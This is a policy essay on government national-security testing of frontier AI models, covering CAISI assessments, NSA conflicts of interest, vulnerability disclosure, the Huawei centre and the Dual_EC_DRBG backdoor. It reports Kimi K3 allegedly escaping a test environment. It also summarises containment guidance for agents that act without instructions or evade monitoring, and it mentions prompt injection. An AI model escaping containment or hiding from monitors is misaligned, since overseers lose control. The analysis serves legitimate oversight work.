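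The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), dated 3 August, came from five Democratic senators: Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly. According to Campus Technology, they asked how officials decide that a model is a national security risk, whether independent experts will take part and how a developer can appeal. They also argued that evaluation ultimately needs to be backed by law, and that unpredictable restrictions could push customers towards foreign models. They requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. This format would be sensible for test results too, because officials would have to justify whatever they put in the annex.

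Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) sought the complete text of the White House framework under the Freedom of Information Act. The act lets agencies withhold properly classified records, so such a request is more likely to produce the procedures than the benchmark. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president directly to release the framework. It was still unpublished the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

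### What CAISI published afterwards

The halt was not complete. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 has a cover date of 8 July but cites the developer's market value on 17 July, so CAISI must have finished or revised it after the cover date. The 21-page document is a good example of how much testers can safely disclose. It names the benchmarks and describes the chips, settings and safeguards used for each test. CAISI kept several question sets private, including 30 requests for help with cyber attacks and a set of sensitive biological questions.

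CAISI's main finding was that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, but well behind the best American models. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but never refused any of ten exploit-writing tasks that were less obviously malicious. CAISI also published the American models' scores for comparison. With the developers' outer filters switched off, Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2 per cent on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 per cent.

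The joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed later in July, and the institutes updated it on 12 August. They warned that they had run only some of their usual cyber tests and had based their estimate of the model's overall cyber ability on a single benchmark. In a letter of 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) cited a report that Kimi K3 had escaped from a third party's test environment and reached the open internet. The institutes had not reported anything like this.

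CAISI does not appear to have published another model assessment by early December. The Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and the White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about it. CAISI helped the NSA and CISA write their October guidance on containing agents during tests, but the guidance includes no results for any model.

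Both July assessments covered Chinese models and concluded that American models were ahead. The findings may well be right, but a government that publishes results only for foreign models gives the public a skewed picture. Readers can't tell whether CAISI found something equally worrying in an unreleased American model. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, complained that even the Chinese assessments had become narrower. In its AI plan, the administration had told CAISI to examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points and to publish the results as appropriate, but CAISI no longer published anything on either subject.

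Removing the security agencies wouldn't guarantee publication. A former official who had led AI diplomacy at the State Department recalled in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the Commerce Department held the results for months because its leaders could not decide what to do with them. A fixed deadline for publishing an unclassified summary might have helped more than a change in classification.

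### The Huawei centre

Britain has combined secret inspection with public judgement before. In 2010 the Chinese company Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, under an agreement with the British government. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held high-level British security clearances and examined the source code of equipment used by British phone companies. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected in 2013 that this amounted to self-policing. The government then set up an oversight board, which the head of the NCSC later chaired. Its members included officials, Huawei executives and people from the phone companies. Accountants audited the centre's independence from Huawei every year.

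The board published annual reports, some of them very critical. In 2019 it said it could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the long-term risks of Huawei's equipment. The centre could not confirm that the code it inspected was the code running in British networks. One product contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, so an engineer fixing a flaw in one copy could easily miss the others. The board also said Huawei had made no material progress on the problems reported a year earlier.

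The public reports helped Huawei in one respect, because the NCSC said in them that it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. That suspicion would have been much harder to answer if everything had stayed secret. The reports also did not give attackers the details of unfixed flaws. But criticism alone didn't make Huawei repair its software quickly. American sanctions on Huawei's chip supply were the immediate cause of the government's decision in 2020 to remove the company from Britain's 5G networks.

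Much of this arrangement could work for AI models. Cleared staff could examine a developer's secrets, and a board that included the developer and its customers could publish a judgement without the dangerous details. The board could also check that the model on sale is the one the testers examined. The two could differ whenever a developer keeps training a model after handing over a copy, and the Huawei centre had the same problem with the code it examined.

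Other parts would carry over less well. The centre's engineers could read source code and find a badly written function, but nobody can read a model's weights and tell how good it is at hacking. Testers have to run the model, and their tests may not bring out everything it can do. An annual report would also be too slow for models that developers replace every few months. Britain also has less influence over American AI developers than it had over Huawei, which accepted the centre because it wanted to sell to British phone companies.

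The biggest difference is that the Huawei board oversaw inspections of a company's product, while under the American order outsiders would mainly want to check the NSA's own benchmark and decisions. The NCSC was therefore a natural chair for the Huawei board. If the NSA led an American board, it would be judging its own work, so somebody else, perhaps NIST's director, would have to lead it.

### Letting some people check

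Governments don't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Four partial measures would catch different mistakes:

| Arrangement | Faults it would probably catch | Faults it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public methods, secret questions | Poor elicitation, too few runs, the wrong version of a model | Wrong answers and broken scoring |
| NIST's testbed with withheld data | Memorised answers, inflated claims by developers | Errors in the withheld data |
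| Briefings to legislators | Long delays, unexplained decisions | Most technical errors |
| Cleared outside assessors | Broken tasks, poor elicitation, a badly chosen threshold | Mistakes they share with the agency |

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 comes close to the first arrangement, since it mixes public and private questions. The NSA could publish the same sort of information about its setup, such as the computing budget and the number of attempts, without naming any targets. An outside engineer could then point out if the budget was too small. The agency could also publish tasks it no longer uses, so that outsiders could find broken ones. Cyber benchmarks become too easy within months, so many tasks would soon be available, but those based on real intelligence or unfixed flaws would have to stay secret.

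In July 2026, NIST launched the testbed described in its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* (2026). Developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them on data it keeps in a closed environment. Every model gets the same data and scoring, and none should have seen the answers in training. The first three tasks are for models that interpret images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme doesn't yet measure hacking ability. Because NIST withholds the data, a wrong reference answer could lower every participant's score without anyone outside NIST seeing why.

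Briefings are the easiest check to arrange because members of the congressional intelligence committees can already receive classified information. They can ask why a decision took three months and threaten to cut the agency's budget if the answer is poor. But they are unlikely to find a faulty test task in an hour's briefing. Second-hand summaries can also leave results in dispute, as happened with the conflicting accounts, one from Senator Warner, of how Mythos performed against classified systems. Congress could instead ask the GAO, which has staff with security clearances, to audit the evaluations, though intelligence agencies have often resisted its audits.

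Outside assessors with security clearances would catch the most errors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It proposed that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. These are non-profits that work mainly for the government. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors examine cloud services for federal use.

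These centres would be more independent of the companies than of the government. The article counted their working relationships with the agencies as an advantage, but an assessor that gets most of its income from the Pentagon may hesitate to call the NSA's benchmark faulty. The NSA itself sponsors one of the suggested centres, at the Institute for Defense Analyses. The Pentagon could reduce the problem by choosing a centre that does little work for the NSA and giving it a contract that the NSA cannot cancel.

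The article acknowledged that adding an assessor would take time and money. An expert can look for broken tasks without a model, so much of the checking could happen before a company submits one. In the example with 15 broken tasks out of 100, an assessor who examined 20 at random would have about a 97 per cent chance of picking at least one broken task, though she would still have to recognise the fault. Finding even one should prompt a full review. The assessors could then publish a short unclassified statement, as the Huawei board did. It would give the number of tasks they examined, how many were faulty and whether the NSA had fixed them.

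## Conflicts between evaluation and the agencies' other missions

An outside assessor can find a broken test task much more easily than it can tell whether the agency running the test wanted a particular result. The NSA breaks into foreign networks, so it might keep quiet about a weakness it could exploit. It also uses AI models in its own work, which might lead it to treat a supplier too gently or too harshly. And because it concentrates on threats to the state, it might leave other kinds of harm untested. There is no public evidence that any of these conflicts has distorted a test of an AI model, but the NSA's earlier work on the security of commercial products had mixed results.

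### Software flaws that spies can use

A model being tested at the NSA might find an unknown flaw in a popular firewall. If the agency told the manufacturer, customers could have a fix within weeks. If it kept the flaw secret, its hackers might use it to get into a foreign ministry, but hospitals with the same firewall would stay exposed to anyone else who found the flaw.

Both countries have a procedure for making this choice. *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. An agency that learns of a new flaw submits it to a board whose members include the Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security departments, the CIA and the Pentagon. The members vote if they cannot agree, and each year they reconsider any flaw they have decided to keep secret. The NSA provides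 the board's secretariat.

GCHQ and the NCSC (2018) published the British procedure and acknowledged that they do not disclose every flaw they find. According to Tech Monitor, a panel of specialists from the intelligence agencies, including the NCSC, considers a flaw first, then a GCHQ board, which can include other departments, and the NCSC's chief executive leads a final review. *The Equities Process*, from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), gives the test as whether keeping a flaw secret has a "clear and overriding" benefit for national security. The commissioner, a senior judge who oversees the intelligence agencies, began reviewing these decisions at GCHQ's request and has had a legal duty to do so since December 2022.

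According to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*, Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, said the default was to disclose flaws unless there was an overriding intelligence case against it or a risk that disclosure would make the product's users less safe. Technology companies welcomed the publication of Britain's procedure for these decisions, but Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process* objected that almost everyone who makes the decisions works in British intelligence. SecurityWeek pointed out that the British and American procedures each exempt flaws shared by the other country's agency, so GCHQ would not review a flaw that came from the NSA.

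Outsiders can't easily tell how strictly officials apply these tests. American agencies disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but the public version of their report did not give the number they kept secret. Even a disclosure may not show whether the agency used the flaw first. When GCHQ reported a flaw to Microsoft, Lawfare suggested that GCHQ might have found it and reported it, used it until an opponent captured it, or caught someone else using it. Lawfare thought all three would reflect well on GCHQ, but in the second case Microsoft's customers would have been exposed while GCHQ used the flaw.

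According to The Washington Post, the NSA used a flaw in Windows for more than five years and told Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the tool that exploited it. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used the same flaw against computers that lacked the fix and disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital and other health trusts in England.

AI models weaken the case for keeping flaws secret, because other models can probably find what one model has found. Researchers at RAND estimated in 2017 that outsiders would discover about 6 per cent of a stock of secret flaws within a year. At that rate, a flaw has about an 83 per cent chance of staying secret for three years (0.94³). If models raised the rate to a hypothetical 30 per cent a year, the chance would fall to about 34 per cent.

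### What a test of an unreleased model can reveal

The American procedure seems to cover the firewall flaw, since it applies to new flaws however the government learns of them. But it makes an exception where an agreement with a private partner restricts disclosure. A confidentiality agreement with the model's developer might accidentally trigger this exception if it covered everything the model produced. The agreement should therefore exclude flaws in other companies' products.

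Executive Order 14409 does not require the NSA to send the Treasury's clearinghouse any flaws that models find during the classified benchmark.

A weakness in the model itself is a harder case. Testers might find wording that reliably makes the model ignore its instructions. The developer would want to know, but the NSA might want to hide that wording in an email to a foreign ministry that uses the model to read its correspondence. The 2017 policy covers flaws in "information systems and technologies". A government lawyer could reasonably argue that this includes models, but no published rule appears to settle the question.

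Nothing similar covers what a test reveals about a model's abilities. Suppose testers find that a new model is extremely good at getting past one company's security software. The software may be working as designed, so this is not a flaw in the usual sense. An evaluator would warn the company and its customers, while a hacker at the same agency might prefer to try the technique on foreign targets first. The order lets officials decide when to share assessments, so the agency with the conflict has a large say in who learns of the finding.

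The NCSC already has a useful rule for a similar problem. Flaws that outsiders report to it are exempt from the equities procedure, and the NCSC will disclose them, as Kevin Townsend reported in SecurityWeek. People would be less willing to report flaws if they thought GCHQ might use them. The NSA could promise developers the same for anything it learns from their unreleased models.

Such a promise would be awkward if a model found a flaw that the NSA was already using. Reporting it would end an intelligence operation. But the model's success would show that the flaw was no longer hard to find, and the developer might release that model within weeks. The board should at least have to reconsider such a flaw immediately instead of waiting for the annual review.

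### Using the models and judging them

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed three days after Executive Order 14409, directs national security agencies to make the most advanced AI models broadly available to their staff "without delay". It gave them 120 days to change their buying procedures so that they could quickly take on new models from several suppliers. It also rescinded President Biden's memorandum of October 2024.

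The directive requires the NSA to help draw up standard methods for testing AI in national security. It also requires the agency's AI Security Center to form partnerships with willing companies to protect their models from theft, which may include joint red-teaming, help with vetting staff and shared research. All of this is useful, but an agency that has helped a company protect a model may find it awkward to later give that model a bad result.

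The NSA also reportedly uses Anthropic's Mythos, one of the models it may have to evaluate. In June, Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* relayed a report that the agency was using the model for offensive purposes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* attributed the story to the Financial Times and added that the model could be used against networks in China or Iran. Officials gave a more cautious account of the NSA's experimental use of Mythos in August. Defense One, relaying The New York Times, reported that the agency was testing American military defences and seeing how well the model could identify weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

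The accounts could both be true if the agency was looking for weaknesses and also breaking in, or if its use of Mythos changed between June and August. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and the public evidence doesn't establish that Mythos has been used in a successful attack.

Using a model every day helps an evaluator. Staff who have tried Mythos on real networks will know where it gets stuck and which tools help it, so they may get more out of it in a test. But they may underestimate competing models, which they have used less.

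The conflict could push a decision either way. A team that depends on Mythos might hesitate to call it dangerous if doing so could delay the next version. But covered status gives the government up to 30 days of early access, so a team eager to use new models might want more of them to qualify. The Congressional Research Service reads the order as directing agencies to assess how models might be used for both defence and attack. If that reading is right, the NSA could learn from the same test which models to worry about and which to buy.

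The directive could also make an agency too harsh an evaluator. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly change a model they depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the directive's policies. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for testing. A military user may see a safeguard that makes a model refuse requests as a defect, even if an evaluator would count it as a strength. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how serious that disagreement can become.

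Britain has a milder version of the problem because Dstl, AISI's partner, belongs to the Ministry of Defence. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, warned in February 2025 that superficial scrutiny could clear models for defence use before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluation, insulated from industry partnerships. There is no public evidence that Dstl has been too lenient with a model, but her warning applies to any laboratory whose main customer is eager to adopt what it tests.

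Executive Order 14409's protections for developers cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, according to its text in the Federal Register. The requirement on use matters most here, because an agency could keep a model secret and still use it to attack someone. But the order does not define the permitted uses. It leaves open whether NSA hackers may try out a model that the developer submitted only for testing, and whether testers may pass on what they learn. The unpublished framework may cover both points.

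Federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without permission. That protects a developer from a leak to a competitor, but it does much less to stop the government from using the information itself.

### Harms that do not threaten the state

Security agencies naturally test for security threats first. A bank's loan-screening model might turn down too many people from one ethnic group. Because this involves no enemy and no hacked computer, intrusion specialists would have no reason to look for the problem and little idea how to find it. The same is true of a chatbot that gives customers bad advice about their pensions.

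This would not matter much if other bodies tested models for other harms. Consumer and data-protection regulators know more than the NSA does about unfair lending, for example, and should do that testing themselves. The risk is that officials will treat the security test as the main test of a model and give it most of the money and early access. The American order goes partly in that direction, since a model can be covered only because of its cyber capability.

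The June directive forbids agencies from developing or using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance. These limits apply to the government's own systems and do not commit anyone to test commercial models for the public. EPIC, a privacy group, argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the directive pays "lip service" even to the civil liberties it mentions.

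There is good evidence against the criticism that the agencies also neglect misbehaviour by the model itself. The October 2026 practices on containing agents, which the NSA helped to write, are mainly about agents that act without instructions. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. The AI system is the source of such an incident, rather than the target, as a computer system is in an ordinary cyber incident. The examples include moving physical machinery, contacting outsiders and making payments without permission, which shows that the agencies were considering more than hacking.

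The advice is also fairly demanding. It covers near misses as well as incidents, and includes working with independent outside auditors. The National Law Review summary lists precautions against an agent that tries to avoid detection. Developers should keep agents away from the monitoring logs, check important facts using models from a different family, and treat an agent's output as a possible attack on the software that monitors it. After an incident during training, they should avoid repairs that would reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect next time.

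The practices ask developers to voluntarily report incidents and near misses to CAISI and the NSA's centre, after making any legally required reports. These voluntary reports should explain the agent's unsanctioned actions as well as the break-in, which could give evaluators valuable evidence about how models behave outside a planned test. But a report might describe a previously unknown flaw that the agent had exploited, and developers would have good reason to ask whether the NSA could keep that flaw secret.

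The document shows that a security agency can help write guidance on misbehaviour, but not whether the NSA tests for misbehaviour or how much of the text it wrote. Members of a NIST consortium also gave feedback, according to ExecutiveGov.

The definition also leaves out some misbehaviour. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them, the document treats the agent's actions as instructed, so they don't count as the primary cause of a control incident. The chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga criticised this exclusion in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* He also complained that the guidance is addressed to laboratories, although about half of the roughly 30 incidents that four laboratories disclosed between July and October had reached an outside party. The gap he describes is real, though his company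 sells security services and could gain from broader guidance.

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may add a part on misuse, malfunction and other harmful unintended actions to its main guide on incidents. That part might eventually cover the bad pension advice. But this is the civilian standards body's work, and it doesn't indicate what the NSA would test.

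### The Orange Book

The NSA has evaluated commercial products for the government before. In 1981 the Pentagon set up a computer security centre at the agency, and in August 1983 the centre published criteria for secure computer systems, known as the Orange Book because of its cover. The ratings ran from D, for minimal protection, to A1, which required a mathematically verified design. Companies volunteered their products and the NSA's evaluators examined them for free, much as the agency now offers to examine AI models.

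The evaluations were thorough but often took two years or more. A company could finish one and find that its customers had moved on to a newer version. Microsoft's Windows NT 3.5 received a C2 rating at the end of July 1995, two months after its successor came out. The rating also covered only computers that were not connected to a network, at a time when businesses were rapidly connecting theirs.

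The documented causes of the delays were ordinary, such as too few evaluators, heavy paperwork and products that kept changing. There seems to be no evidence that the NSA delayed ratings to keep products easy to attack. The agency later let companies carry a rating over to new versions after a lighter review. In the late 1990s, the government moved evaluations to approved commercial laboratories under an international standard.

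The agency's mission had a clearer effect on what the book measured, which was mainly how well a system stopped people from reading secrets above their clearance. In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accountancy firm Ernst & Whinney, argued that businesses worried more about fraud and error. A bank, for example, needs to know that a clerk can't secretly change a balance, even if the clerk is allowed to see it. The NSA's evaluators overlooked this because they had written down what security meant to the people they worked for.

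### The Computer Security Act of 1987

In 1984 President Ronald Reagan made the NSA's director responsible for the security of government computer systems, including those holding sensitive but unclassified information. Two years later the White House broadened the meaning of "sensitive", and officials visited companies that sold database access to ask about their customers. Members of Congress, librarians and businesses objected to an intelligence agency having so much influence over civilian information. Congress then limited the NSA's authority over civilian computers.

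The Computer Security Act of 1987, which Reagan signed in January 1988, made the National Bureau of Standards (renamed NIST later that year) responsible for security standards for unclassified federal systems. The NSA remained responsible for classified systems, and the law required the bureau to draw on the NSA's technical advice where appropriate.

The Computer Security Act of 1987 gave NIST authority over security standards for unclassified federal computer systems, but NIST had far fewer cryptographers than the NSA. In 1989 the two agencies agreed to set up a joint working group with three members from each. Critics in Congress argued that the agreement gave the NSA back some of the influence the Act had taken away. The Act did not settle what NIST should do if it could not check the NSA's advice.

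### Dual_EC_DRBG

That problem became serious with a standard for generating random numbers. Encryption depends on numbers that an attacker cannot guess, and a computer usually produces them by repeatedly transforming a secret starting number. In 2006 NIST approved four ways of doing this. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA and was much slower than the others.

The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure in which multiplying a point by a number is easy but working backwards is extremely hard. At each step the generator multiplies Q by its secret number s and publishes most of the result. It multiplies P by s to get its next secret number. Whoever chose the points could know a number d for which P = dQ. They could then multiply sQ by d to get the generator's next secret number, because d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, and predict everything it produces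 afterwards. The generator leaves 16 bits out of each published result, but an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out at a conference in August 2007. They did not claim that anyone had the number d. NIST kept the method in its standard. The standard let users generate their own points, but few had any reason to.

In September 2013 The New York Times, The Guardian and ProPublica reported on documents from Edward Snowden about the NSA's efforts to weaken encryption. The Times wrote that internal memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered a weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator in a NIST standard. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using it. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in a widely used product. RSA denied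 that it had knowingly weakened its products. NIST removed the generator from its draft standard in April 2014.

People often run the known facts together with the likely explanation:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Whoever chose the points could have kept a secret key | Documented, since anyone can check the mathematics |
| The NSA supplied the points and promoted the method | Documented in accounts by NIST staff and the NSA |
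| RSA received $10 million to make it the default | Reported by Reuters from unnamed sources |
| The NSA deliberately built in the weakness | Inferred from the design and press descriptions of leaked memos |
| The NSA kept the key and used it | Inferred, with no published document that proves it |

The inference that the NSA acted deliberately is strong. Michael Wertheimer, who had led the NSA's research, later said it was regrettable that the agency kept supporting the method after 2007, but he did not admit that the method was a back door.

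The weakness also spared others most of the work of building a back door. In 2015 the network company Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Researchers showed that in 2012 somebody had replaced Juniper's version of the point Q with a different one, which would let whoever held the matching key read supposedly private traffic.

An outside panel that reviewed NIST's part in the affair advised it in July 2014 to hire more cryptographers, and said NIST must be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. The same advice would suit a civilian institute that relies on an agency to judge how dangerous a model is, because having the final decision is of little use if the institute can't tell when the agency is wrong.

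### What attackers can teach defenders

Agencies that attack systems may still have a place in testing them. In the 1970s, the NSA helped IBM strengthen part of the design of an earlier encryption standard, the Data Encryption Standard, against a form of attack that academics did not publish until about 1990. Outsiders were suspicious of that part of the design for years. But according to the agency's own declassified history, it also pressed for a shorter key, which made the cipher easier to break by trying every possible key.

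Britain has deliberately kept its cyber defenders inside an intelligence agency. Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret* quotes Levy's argument that if the NCSC were separate, the intelligence agencies would still look for flaws, but the NCSC would see fewer of them and have less say in what happened to them. This is a good argument, particularly as the NCSC's chief executive has a leading role in the final decision, and a defender outside the agency might never learn that there was a decision to make.

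However, the argument depends on the NCSC being willing to overrule its colleagues, and outsiders can't see how often it does. Germany, by contrast, created a separate federal office for information security in 1991, partly from an office that had belonged to its foreign intelligence service. Nobody has shown publicly that either arrangement has made a country's computers safer.

The argument is also weaker for AI models. GCHQ's hackers would look for software flaws even if the NCSC were not part of GCHQ, but an agency gets an unreleased model only if a developer chooses to provide it. If developers stopped trusting the agency, its testers would lose access to unreleased models and its hackers would gain nothing from the arrangement.

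### Separate staff, written limits and civilian leadership

The simplest precaution is to stop the people who test a model from also using it in operations. Complete separation would deprive the evaluation of expertise, because the best intrusion specialists are usually the ones who break into real networks. An agency could get most of their knowledge by having them write tasks and build ranges before the model arrives. A different team would then run the tests, and the specialists would see the model only when other customers did. If the testers needed help with a puzzling transcript, they could show the specialists an extract.

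A separate evaluation team within the NSA would still report to the same director, who under the current order decides which models are covered and is also responsible for attacks, defence and the agency's own use of AI. A panel that President Barack Obama appointed after the Snowden leaks recommended in 2013 that the NSA's defensive arm become a separate agency. The government did not adopt the proposal, and in 2016 the NSA instead merged much of its defensive and offensive work. It set up a new cybersecurity directorate in 2019.

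Written limits can apply to the director too. An agreement could require the NSA to use a submitted model only for testing, to report any flaws it finds in other companies' products, and to delete its copy when the test ends. The agency would record every session so that its inspector general could check compliance. The NSA has accepted written limits before. The contract officials were completing in May barred it from using Anthropic's model on Americans' data. In Britain, Parliament could extend the commissioner's existing duty to cover flaws in models and what agencies learn from testing them.

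Limits on an agency are less effective when breaches are likely to go unnoticed. Checking whether an agency has deleted a copy of a model is fairly easy, but finding out whether a tester has mentioned a clever technique to a friend in operations is much harder. The order gives developers no right to sue, so a company that suspected a breach would need rights in its own contract, and would probably hesitate to use them against such an important customer.

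Civilian leadership solves more of the problem, because the person making the decisions does not also run hacking operations. It also makes it easier for evaluations to cover harms that do not threaten the state. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American companies, and AISI belongs to a department that wants AI firms to invest in Britain. Either might be too lenient with a developer for reasons unrelated to espionage.

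A civilian leader would also face NIST's old difficulty in questioning the NSA's advice. CAISI has far fewer staff than AISI, so it is less able to question an agency's judgement of a model. If Congress wanted CAISI to make the decision on covered models, it would have to fund enough cleared engineers and intrusion specialists at CAISI to rerun the NSA's most important tests.
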